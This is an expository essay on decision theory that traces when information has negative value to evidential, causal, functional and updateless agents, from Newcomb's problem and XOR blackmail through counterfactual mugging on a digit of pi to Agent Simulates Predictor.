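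An evidential agent who looks inside B will take both boxes whatever she sees, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and $1,000 is more than nothing. The predictor foresees this, so if she looks, she will probably find B empty. She expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she does not. The information is therefore worth −$979,000 to her, and she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid it.

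The predictor need not be nearly so accurate. If it is right with probability r, an evidential agent expects to gain $2,000,000r − $1,001,000 by not looking, which is positive once r exceeds 0.5005. If the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, she should pay up to $199,000 not to look.

A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so looking is worth nothing to her, and not looking would not make her richer. She would therefore not pay to avoid it. She would gain from a commitment to take only B if she made it before the predictor acted. For an evidential agent, not looking serves the same purpose as that commitment, because she takes only B when she doesn't know what it contains.

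The next table separates the effect of looking from the effect of the forecast. It gives the chooser's average winnings, assuming that she takes only B if she has not looked and both boxes if she has, and that the predictor knows this.

| | The predictor expected no look | The predictor expected a look |
|---|---|---|
| She does not look and takes only B | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| She looks and takes both | $991,000 | $11,000 |

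The table for Osborne's game has the same shape. Within each column the forecast is fixed, and looking gains the chooser $1,000 because she then takes box A as well. Moving from the left column to the right costs her $980,000. If she could look without the predictor having foreseen it, she should.

In Osborne's game, however, the row player changed his move because he knew the column player had learned something. Newcomb's predictor has already filled the box or left it empty before the chooser decides whether to look, so looking cannot empty it. A causal theorist therefore compares the figures within a column and treats the box's contents as independent of her decision. An evidential theorist compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, because the forecast is nearly always correct and the probability of a full box is 0.99 if she declines to look but 0.01 if she looks. If the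 predictor watched her accept or refuse the look before it filled the box, the two theorists would agree that someone with her habits should refuse.

### Why the copying argument fails her

According to the copying argument, the evidential agent could look and then take only B anyway. If she were certain to do so, the predictor would have foreseen that too, and she would still expect $990,000. But once she has seen the contents, she will take both boxes.

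Her later self resembles the smoker's, though she wants as much money as possible throughout. Looking changes the connection between her acts and the contents of box B. Before she looks, the probability that B is full is 0.99 if she takes only B and 0.01 if she takes both. After she looks, it is 1 if she saw the money and 0 if she did not, whichever boxes she takes. As in Ramsey's graph, her present probability for a fact is the average of those she may have after learning something. But the present gap of 0.98 between her two probabilities is not an average of the later gaps, which are zero whatever she sees.

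Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007) turns this into an objection to evidential theory. His principle of Desire Reflection requires that an agent find an act as desirable now as she expects, on average, to find it later. He argues that evidential theory violates this principle and causal theory does not. To support the principle, he imagines a friend who shares the agent's beliefs and values and then learns something more. The friend may not tell her what he has learned, but he may advise her, and surely she should take his advice. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who has looked into B will advise the evidential agent to take both boxes, whatever he saw, yet she takes only B even though she knows in advance what he would advise.

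She can answer that people who ignore this friend leave with about $990,000 on average, while people who follow his advice leave with about $11,000. Arntzenius dismisses this argument, which philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?". Isaacs and Levinstein set out the usual causal reply. Among people who walk into a room where B is full, those who take both boxes leave with more, and the same is true where B is empty. On this view, evidential agents leave with more on average because they tend to walk into rooms where B is full. Arntzenius still does not conclude that causal theory is right, because he thinks its advice is unstable in some other problems.

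Isaacs and Levinstein reject evidential theory too, but they think Optional Newcomb is a weak case against it. The chooser pays to stop her later self from doing something she now considers a mistake. If she could bind that later self to take only B, she would do so and keep her dollar. The employer in Crémer's model sensibly stays uninformed for a similar reason.

In one case, no later choice is at stake. A prisoner's captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, they show him a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if he will be tortured and 0.1 if he will go free. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. They then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, and he is certain that he decides the same way each time. A red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture if he is someone who does not pay, but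 about 87 per cent if he is someone who pays (in the version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in full), because his earlier payment may have made the light red. Under evidential theory, he should therefore pay.

Paying does not affect the torture, since the coin has already landed. The prisoner has paid for a less accurate warning, and nobody else reacts to what he knows. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential theory "commends the ostrich as rational", and this example supports his complaint better than Newcomb's problem does. The example requires memory loss or a twin who always makes the same choice, but it does not require a predictor.

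### Causal agents who refuse to look

As early as 1982, Skyrms described evidential agents who expect to be worse off if they learn more. Maher's *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (1990) shows that causal theory can also advise against a free observation when acts are "symptomatic", meaning that they are evidence for some state of the world without helping to cause it. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz traces the trouble to problems where the decision to learn is itself symptomatic.

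Suppose a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has hidden $100 in one of two boxes. It put the money in the red box if it expected the chooser to accept a free tip about where the money is, and in the blue box if it expected her to decline. The tip names the correct box 60 per cent of the time, and she may open only one box. She is almost certain she will decline, so she assigns a probability of about 0.99 to the money being in the blue box. If she declines, she will open the blue box, with an expected payoff of about $99.

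If she accepts the tip, accepting it will convince her that the money is in the red box, and a tip this weak will not change her mind. She will then open the red box. But accepting the tip cannot move the money, so under causal theory the plan's value depends on her present probabilities, which make it worth about $1. The tip is worth about −$98, so she refuses it.

This refusal is hard to defend by its results, because people who accept the tip and open the red box find the money 99 per cent of the time. An evidential agent expects $99 either way, so she is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Whether the causal agent refuses also depends on what she expected herself to do. If she had been almost certain that she would accept the tip, she would have paid for it by the same reasoning.

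Maher finds that under causal theory, making a free observation is never irrational if the agent can control her future choices. In this example, she would lose nothing by hearing the tip if she committed herself to opening the blue box anyway. Commitment would also remove the evidential agent's reason not to look inside the boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed and Salow raise doubts about Good's theorem for reasons unrelated to predictors. One of their examples is a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and she will lose. The same thing happens at every position, since the neighbours of an even number are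 odd. Someone who knows this about herself and must choose whether to bet should prefer not to glance.

The clock example assumes that the viewer can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Otherwise she could work out that only a hand at 53 would have left her with those three numbers. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this assumption. Even if it is correct, the example gives the evidential agent little help, because her problem arises even though she sees exactly what is in the box.

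Their advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question suits her better, as long as she does not have to see the answer before choosing. She would gladly let a machine look into B for her and take A as well only if B was empty. If the predictor fills B whenever it expects the machine to leave A, her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

### A letter about termites

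In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent can at least defend her choice by pointing to her winnings. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), uses a problem in which she doesn't have that defense. The problem, from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, is called XOR blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two claims is true.

A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. The rumour has a 1 per cent chance of being true. A greedy but honest predictor that never errs finds out whether it is true and drafts a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are termites or she will pay on receiving it, but not both. The letter explains this rule.

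Suppose an evidential agent opens the letter. Paying would then imply that the house has no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing would imply that it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays.

Because she would pay, she receives the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time. The blackmailer collects $990 from her on average, and paying does not reduce her 1 per cent chance of termites. An agent who refuses to pay receives the letter only when she has termites. Her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, against $10,990 for the agent who pays.

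An evidential agent who understands this before the post comes should pay up to $990 for a mailbox she can never open. She must also avoid learning whether it holds a letter, since she would learn as much from the letter's arrival as from reading it. Once she had the letter, she would pay any demand below $1,000,000, so if the demand were $500,000, the sealed mailbox would be worth $495,000 to her.

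A slightly fallible predictor could exploit her too. If its forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time, then among agents who hold the letter, those who refuse to pay have an even chance of termites and those who pay have a chance of about 1 in 10,000. That difference is worth far more to her than $1,000.

Some evidential theorists hope to avoid such results by appealing to self-knowledge. Ellery Eells argued that an agent can feel her own inclination before she acts, so she learns nothing more about the world from the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the homeowner pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly, because the letter ties the absence of termites to whether she actually pays. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the case supports Lewis's charge, though they prefer the example of the prisoner's lights, which needs no exotic predictor.

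A causal agent refuses to pay, because paying does not remove termites. She has no reason to seal her mailbox.

### Choosing what a procedure will output

Under functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent takes only box B, refuses to pay the blackmailer, and does not need to avoid looking in either case. She treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor contains an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, so when she imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor forecast this and left B empty. When she imagines paying the blackmailer, she imagines that the letter would have been sent under different conditions, but she does not imagine the termites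 gone, because their presence doesn't depend on her decision.

This makes the theory similar to causal theory, except that it counts more things as influenced by a choice. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that it cannot recommend managing the news, as evidential theory does, though it may have other faults.

The difference is sharpest when both boxes are transparent, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. The predictor fills B only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both boxes are full. Causal and evidential agents would take both, so they nearly always find B empty. A functional agent takes only B, even when she can see the million in it. She reasons that if her procedure took both boxes on seeing them full, she would probably not be seeing them full. Looking is worth $10 to her because she can take A in the rare cases where the predictor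 errs and she finds B empty, which brings her expected winnings to $990,010, the same as the evidential agent with the machine.

| | Value of seeing into box B | Value of reading the blackmailer's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent | −$979,000 | −$990 |
| Causal agent | $0 | $0 |
| Functional agent | $10 | $0 |

Yudkowsky and Soares count this in their theory's favour, but their claim that functional agents do not assign negative expected value to information is too strong in general. A functional agent would still frighten the photographer's bird if she walked up to the hedge. She would also lose the money in B by looking if the predictor emptied it for anyone who looked, whatever they went on to take. Her theory protects her when information would harm her through her own later choice, including when someone else has anticipated that choice.

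The protection works like the binding refusals that Schelling's bargainers needed. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret and cost her victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000 within a day. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Evidential and causal agents pay, so the blackmailer targets them. A functional agent refuses, without needing a contract or a sealed mailbox to bind her, provided that the blackmailer rarely misjudges her. If the chance of a mistaken threat is 0.09 per cent, an agent who refuses loses $900 on average, while one who pays loses $1,000.

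The theory still lacks a satisfactory account of what would happen if a function gave a different output. A function's output is a matter of logic, so the question is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has such an account, and their formal version takes as given a map of what depends on the agent's procedure. The map is easy to draw for an exact copy of the agent. It is much less clear how far a shrewd acquaintance's forecast depends on the agent's procedure, and the theory's advice depends on the answer.

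A more basic objection concerns what the agent does when the predictor has erred. Suppose the blackmailer misjudges a functional agent and the threat arrives. She knows that the program is running and that she can stop it for $1,000. Under her theory, she should refuse and lose $1,000,000, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept. The essay *Can you control the past?* discusses following policies that an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what she now knows, as updateless agents do. According to the essay, the most immediate objection to such policies is that they can require her to take a lower payoff even when she is certain what the payoffs are.

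The defence is that agents who refuse in this situation lose less on average because they seldom face it. A critic can grant this and reply that it shows only why one should become such an agent before any blackmailer makes a forecast. A causal theorist can consistently recommend committing in advance if you can and paying if you did not. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory under which agents should stop following it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice.

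The critic's distinction seems sound to the extent that the victim's choice cannot affect whether the threat was made. But anyone who accepts it must also accept that a rational agent may have reason to avoid information, because she cannot count on her later self to act as she now wishes. The functional agent avoids this problem only by acting, after she has seen the facts, as she would have chosen to before she saw them. That costs her $1,000 when she can see the million and $999,000 when she has received the mistaken threat.

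## An agent asked to pay on a digit of pi it has not computed

A functional agent refuses a blackmailer even after the threat has arrived, because refusing was the better policy beforehand. In another problem, the same reasoning leads her to give money away. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, describes it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and unerring predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega works out whether she would have paid on tails, and gives her $10,000 if so. She first hears of this when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money, and the two will never meet again.

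She can no longer gain anything by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for refusing. Causal and evidential agents both refuse when Omega asks, although LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A contract that punished her for refusing would solve the problem, but she learns of the offer too late to sign one.

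Nesov's agent cannot choose to stay ignorant, because she learns how the coin landed from Omega's request. Suppose instead that Omega covers the coin and asks her for a binding answer on whether she will pay $100 if it is tails. She may look under the cover before answering, and Omega makes its forecast only after she has decided whether to look. If she does not look, she says yes and expects to gain $4,950. If she looks, she says no when she sees tails, and when she sees heads she gets nothing, because Omega predicts that she would have said no on tails. Looking therefore lowers her expected gain by $4,950, whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory.

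### Choosing a policy and then looking

Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, proposed a theory that removes this cost, which people later called updateless decision theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the agent as a program whose input is everything she remembers and perceives, and whose output is an act. She has a list of ways the world might be, each with a fixed weight. When an input arrives, she works out how all the worlds on the list would go if her program responded to that input with each possible act, and picks the act with the highest weighted total value.

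The updateless agent still gives weight to worlds that her input seems to exclude. When Omega tells her that the coin landed tails, she keeps the heads world at a weight of ½. She pays because Omega's forecast in that world depends on what her program does when it receives the input "tails".

An updateless agent can still learn in the ordinary sense. In another of Wei Dai's examples, she draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and scores points for accurately stating the chance that the next ball is red. Her best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so she says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after drawing a red ball, as an agent who updates would. The two kinds of agent act differently when what an agent does in one case affects what happens to her in another.

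McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version in which the agent chooses her whole policy at once. For every mapping f from inputs to acts, she computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the ways E that things might go, M(f, E) is the probability she gives to E if she follows f, and U(E) is its utility. She then follows the best mapping whatever input arrives.

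This calculation takes no input, so seeing the coin cannot change her mind. If she knows that she will see it, she can choose a mapping that responds to it or one that gives the same action whatever it shows. Savage's point that a person is free to ignore an observation therefore holds for her. Looking has no value to her here, because she agrees to pay either way. As with Newcomb's boxes, she would still lose if Omega penalised her for looking.

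She also doesn't need to bind herself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove this in *Understanding Trust*, assuming that her results depend only on how she acts. Rewriting her own program is then no better than a policy of acting from the start as the rewritten program would, and she has already compared that policy with all the others.

A card game shows that the problem can arise without a perfect predictor. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a game in which Alice receives a High or a Low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, under scoring rules that make honesty his best choice, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she looks and sees a Low card, her best move is to show it, because she then loses nothing. Bob can then infer that a hidden card is High, so a High card costs her $1 and her average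 loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents.

An updateless Alice keeps her card hidden whatever it is. An Alice who updates could do just as well by letting Bob see that she has not looked at her card, which would be worth 25 cents to her.

### A digit in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. The digit is 8, but an agent who has not computed it has no reason to think it more likely to be even than odd.

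*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) recasts the problem as one program writing another. The first program cannot compute the digit, but its successor will be able to, and the first receives whatever the successor wins or loses. The first program only has to decide whether its successor will pay if the digit is even. Choosing to have it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the two are equally likely, the bet has an expected value of $4,950.

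If the agent computes the digit first and acts on the result, she refuses to pay when it is even. When it is odd, Omega works out that she would have refused on finding it even, and gives her nothing. She ends up with nothing either way, so computing the digit before she answers is worth −$4,950. The table gives her winnings under this and other plans.

| | Digit odd | Digit even | Average, judged beforehand |
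|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees to pay before computing | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| She computes, then acts on the result | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| She computes, but keeps to her earlier judgement | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| She computes and acts on the result, but Omega expects her to pay | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

If Omega's forecast stayed the same, knowing the digit would save her $50 on average, because she would avoid paying $100 half the time. But knowing the digit changes the forecast, which costs her $5,000.

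Omega cannot make this forecast by predicting what she will actually do, because if the digit is odd, she will never correctly compute it and find that it is even. Nesov's Omega therefore takes her program, replaces the result of the calculation with "even", and runs the altered program. An agent might plan to pay only if the digit is odd, hoping that Omega, knowing that it is odd, will forecast a payment. This plan fails because the altered program uses "even" as the result of the calculation and so does not pay.

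Nesov also suggests imagining that Omega picks the position of the digit at random. The alternative to an even digit is then an odd digit at some other position, and both cases are possible. That version is very close to the coin toss. It is harder to say what the agent should do if Omega would have used the same digit regardless.

### Staying ignorant or staying bound

An agent who would act on the result can protect herself by answering before she computes the digit. She has to stay ignorant only until her answer binds her, whereas the smoker in Carrillo and Mariotti's model had to go on not knowing his risk. But this works only if Omega accepts answers in advance. In Nesov's story, Omega announces the digit when it asks for the money, so she learns it before she can answer.

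Staying ignorant is also wasteful if the digit has other uses. Suppose someone offers her $1,000 for correctly saying whether it is odd or even, and wants the answer before she deals with Omega. If she guesses, she expects $500 from this offer and $4,950 from Omega, for a total of $5,450. If she computes the digit and refuses to pay Omega if it is even, she gets only the $1,000. She would do best to compute the digit, collect the $1,000 and still pay Omega if it is even, for an average of $5,950.

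To do that, she needs logical updatelessness, which extends updatelessness to the results of her own computations. One instruction to herself is enough for a single digit she has thought about in advance. Scott Garrabrant argues in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) that logical updatelessness is much harder as a general way of making decisions.

In the simple models of updateless agents, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only empirical facts, such as how a coin landed. Her later selves are no more capable than she is, so she can choose a mapping from observations to acts that she fully understands, and they can follow it without thinking. An agent who learns mathematics over time will have later selves who are more capable than she is now. She can't list every result they might reach and assign the right act to each, so she has to choose a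 complicated program for them to run, and she can't foresee their reasoning.

For example, she might leave an instruction to honour every bargain she would have accepted before doing the mathematics. Later she faces a bargain about a theorem she had not heard of when she left the instruction. She must then estimate the odds she would have given the theorem, without letting the proof she now has influence the estimate, while using the same mathematics for all her other decisions. Her earlier self had no easy way to check that she would do this faithfully rather than find a reason to keep the $100.

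Garrabrant treats this as one case of a wider problem in which a limited agent directs a more powerful one, as when a person directs an AI system. Whatever is in control must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, but the later agent must use all her ability to serve it.

Later work has clarified the difficulty without removing it. Demski and Garrabrant note that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, while real agents keep thinking of new possibilities. Demski and colleagues concede that no powerful agent could realistically choose all her responses in one calculation. Their second theorem covers an agent who chooses each response separately, as in Wei Dai's first version, but it needs an extra assumption about coordination. Suppose she presses a red or a green button on two occasions, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for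 red both times and otherwise nothing. If she expects to press red on the other occasion, she will press red on this one too. The theorem assumes that she never gets stuck in this way.

### Which stage of ignorance counts

An agent who keeps to her earlier judgement has to know which one to use. If she gives probability p to an odd digit, a policy of paying is worth $10,000p − $100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/101. Suppose she starts with p at 1/2, and a quick but fallible calculation then leaves her 99.5 per cent sure that the digit is even. Paying is worth $4,950 by her judgement before the calculation and −$49.50 by her judgement just after it, so she cannot follow both. If she calculates a little before fixing her policy, she avoids some bad bargains but also loses some good ones.

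The problem gets worse the further back she goes. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether an agent who has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4 should keep accepting bargains that help copies of her in worlds where it equals 5. One commenter replies that an agent would know such a simple fact before she could commit to anything. That seems right for simple sums, but it does not show where to draw the line between them and the 10,000th digit of pi.

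*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) reports that updateless theorists disagree about how far back an agent should go for the beliefs that guide her choices. Some would go back to before she existed, in case others reasoned about her program when deciding whether to create her. The essay argues that an agent bound by such early beliefs may follow a bad strategy forever because she was once wrong about mathematics. It favors an evidential agent who chooses her commitments using everything she currently knows, but notes that this agent might start rewriting herself as soon as she is created, when she knows almost nothing.

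Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) examines how long an agent should keep acting on her starting beliefs. In his example, Omega returns every week forever and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given her $10,000 every week in which it predicted that she would have paid. By her original probabilities, the hundredth payment is as good a bargain as the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski expects this to make many readers uneasy, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

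An agent's starting beliefs can also include odd assumptions that evidence would normally correct. Demski imagines an agent who starts out thinking she is equally likely to live on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, she should refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even if she has lived there all her life and never seen a lizard.

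Demski suggests a compromise in which the agent applies updateless reasoning to her beliefs from some earlier time, and that time moves forward, so that every fact she learns eventually counts. She would pay Omega for a while and then stop. LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the general approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an agent in the original proposal revises her starting beliefs when she becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to choose such beliefs.

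By her original standards, an agent who adopts this compromise and will stop paying after 100 weeks gives up an expected $4,950 for every week after that, so at the start she would still want to commit herself to keep paying. Demski replies that this reason for committing is only as good as the starting beliefs behind it, and that agents are often still working out which starting beliefs to endorse. The reply is persuasive about Lizard World but less so about a coin that everyone agrees was fair.

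*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a more exact answer for some cases. Suppose Omega asks for $1 if a certain bit is 0 and pays $2 if it is 1, on the usual condition. The agent can first look at a second bit, which matches the first 75 per cent of the time. If she always pays, she expects ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. If she looks and pays only when the second bit is 1, she expects ½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

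Looking helps her because Omega keeps the second bit's actual value when working out what she would have done. If Omega always imagined it as 0, the same plan would never earn her the $2 but would sometimes cost her $1, so she would lose 12.5 cents on average. The essay proves, by applying Good's argument to policies instead of acts, that information Omega holds fixed never has negative value. She should therefore learn everything Omega would hold fixed, and choose her policy before learning the rest. The proof relies on ordinary probability, so it does not strictly cover mathematical facts.

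### The probability of a false statement

The agent's probability of ½ also needs a justification, since ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of pi. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an alternative called logical induction, which gives each arithmetical sentence a price every day, as if it were a stock, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. A limited agent can use these prices as something like probabilities. But the prices change as more theorems are proved, so an updateless agent would still have to decide which day's prices to keep.

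*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop to find fixed weights instead. The attempt considers complete but possibly inconsistent theories. Each theory's quality is the chance that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, and each statement gets the quality of the best theory that includes it. The attempt ran into trouble when Omega had to evaluate what the agent would have done if a digit of pi had been different.

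The right odds also depend on how Omega chose the fact. A comment in *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* gives the example of the first digit of a big tower of exponents. Such digits follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common, so the digit is odd about 61 per cent of the time. The agent may also suspect that Omega deliberately picked an even digit to collect her $100, although Nesov rules this out. If she gives that suspicion probability s, paying is worth $4,950(1 − s) − $100s, which is positive until s reaches about 98 per cent, so her decision does not depend much on the exact odds.

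It depends much more on what Omega computes. In the discussion below Nesov's second post, Wei Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if an odd digit of pi were even. The answer depends on how Omega is built. Omega could instead ask what she would do if told that the digit was even, and find out by running her program on that message. But if she checks the digit herself, she will find that the message is false.

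Omega cannot use logic alone to determine what she would do if the digit were even, because everything follows from a false assumption. If the digit is odd, Omega can prove both that she pays if it is even and that she refuses if it is even. Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggest that Omega should accept whichever statement has the shorter proof. One of them asks why an agent should lose money merely because the digit's value happens to have a short proof.

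*Doubts about Updatelessness* develops this objection with an agent that computes pi by many methods at once, some encrypted and some self-checking. To make them all agree on the wrong digit, Omega would have to change the mathematics behind each one, and then whatever that mathematics depends on, until it had changed all of mathematics. If Omega changes only the most obvious calculations, the agent can tell that something is wrong.

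Such an agent can profit from knowing the digit. If it is odd, she adopts the policy of paying whenever a calculation appears to show that it is even. This costs her nothing, because no real calculation will show that, and Omega gives her $10,000 for having the policy. If the digit is even, she refuses to pay. She averages $5,000, as in the last row of the table, so computing the digit is worth $50 to her instead of −$4,950.

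Two agents who act identically in every real situation can therefore get different amounts, because Omega can alter the calculations of one but not the other. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair. The problem would also fall outside the theorem of Demski and colleagues, who assume that only an agent's behaviour affects her results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes agents that are uncertain which program describes their universe and which policy they are following. These agents avoid the unsolved question of what would happen if an algorithm had a different output. This approach may help an agent reason about a predictor, but it does not specify what Omega does in Nesov's problem.

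### Paying once the digit is known

Even if Omega's method were clear, an agent who has computed the digit and found an 8 may doubt that she should hand over $100, because the coin might have landed heads but the 10,000th digit could never have been odd. One commenter on the 2012 essay argues that an agent who sees how a coin landed learns which of the possible worlds she is in, while an agent who sees a proof learns which worlds are possible at all. On this view, she should pay in the coin case but not in the digit case.

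Another commenter doubts that the two kinds of ignorance differ so much. Suppose an ordinary fact is locked in a safe, and the agent can work out the combination by solving a mathematical problem. Her ignorance of what is in the safe feels just like her ignorance of the solution. This is a good reason to use similar probabilities for both before she solves the problem, but it doesn't show that she should keep using them afterwards.

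The dispute about paying is partly about which moment's perspective should guide the agent. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, observes that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the perspective they have when they decide. Its defenders can therefore tell the agent to keep her $100, as they can tell the blackmailer's victim to pay, unless she bound herself beforehand. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) similarly defended standard theory by arguing that a decision rule is not flawed just because it leads to disaster for agents who cannot bind themselves, if it does so only for them. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds that this claim has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it.

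Wei Dai argued that the agent can have a reason to pay even if she doesn't care about impossible worlds. In this argument, Omega predicts her answer by running a copy of her program, altered to calculate "even" when the digit is odd. If her calculation returns "even", she may be the real agent facing an even digit, or she may be the copy, in which case the digit is odd and her answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000. If she treats these as equally likely, paying has an expected value of $4,950 even after she has computed the digit. This reasoning applies only if Omega really runs such a copy and she has no way to tell if she is the copy.

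Nesov was also unsure whether a human should pay. He had changed his mind several times, and he trusted the theory in the meantime. An agent who has not yet computed the digit can protect herself without settling the question. If she expects to be persuaded after computing the digit that she should keep the $100, she should give Omega a binding answer before computing it.

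## An agent that can compute what its predictor will say

Computing the digit of pi hurts the agent in Nesov's problem because Omega forecasts what she will do with the result. In a problem credited to Gary Drescher and known as Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent computes the forecast itself. The problem is the same as Newcomb's, except that the agent has more computing power than the predictor. She can simulate the predictor exactly. The predictor cannot simulate her in detail, and knows only how she makes decisions and how much she can compute.

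She runs the simulation and learns whether box B is full. Like the evidential agent who looks inside, she takes both boxes whatever she finds, because that is always worth $1,000 more. The predictor cannot follow her simulation, but it knows that she will run it and then take both boxes. It therefore leaves B empty, and she gets $1,000.

An agent who makes decisions the same way but cannot run the simulation doesn't know the forecast. She expects it to match her choice, so she takes only B. The predictor foresees this and fills B. She gets $1,000,000, so the ability to compute the forecast is worth −$999,000.

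An agent who computes the predictor's forecast learns what is in box B without opening it. An updateless agent can look into the box and still take only B, because she compares policies without using what she has seen. But if she simulates the predictor as part of that comparison, she learns the forecast before she has settled on a policy, and taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more than taking only B.

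She could apparently falsify any forecast she had computed, but she has no reason to, so the problem need not contradict itself. In her simulation, the predictor concludes that she will take both boxes, and she then takes both.

Resolving not to run the simulation helps her only if the predictor can tell that she will keep her resolution. If she could give up her extra computing power and the predictor would know, she should be willing to pay up to $999,000 to do so. A causal agent would gain nothing by giving it up, because she takes both boxes anyway.

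### What the predictor has to prove

The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* uses a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev to explain how a weak predictor could be right about a stronger reasoner. In the model, both parties search for proofs. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and has time for a very long search. The predictor uses the stronger axioms of set theory but can examine only fairly short proofs.

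The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can repeat it in full and prove what the forecast was. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and if it is empty, the best the agent can prove is that taking both yields $1,000.

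The predictor has no time to repeat the agent's search, but it can still reason about the search because set theory can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. It needs a short proof that the agent will discover the forecast, whatever it is, and that an agent who has discovered it takes both boxes.

In the post's other version, the agent uses set theory and runs a short proof search, while the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and runs a long one. The agent cannot retrace the predictor's work, but it can prove in a few lines that the predictor will find a proof that the agent takes only B exactly if the agent does take only B. So the agent proves that taking only B yields $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes only B. The predictor retraces the agent's short search and fills the box.

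The two versions differ in their axioms as well as their computing power, so the comparison does not isolate the harm done by extra power. A commenter on the post notes that the first agent cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One could argue that the agent therefore has no grounds for trusting the predictor and is right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves it would get nothing by taking only B and fails to prove it would get $1,000,000.

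### Choosing a rule early and computing later

The agent would do well to settle on a policy after she has done some computing but before she has computed the forecast. Standard theories of rational choice have no place for such a point because they assume that an agent can perform all the relevant computations, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a method for choosing a policy at such a point. It uses a logical inductor, a program that prices mathematical sentences as if they were stocks. No trader with limited computing time can exploit these prices for unlimited profit, and the prices become more accurate the longer the program runs.

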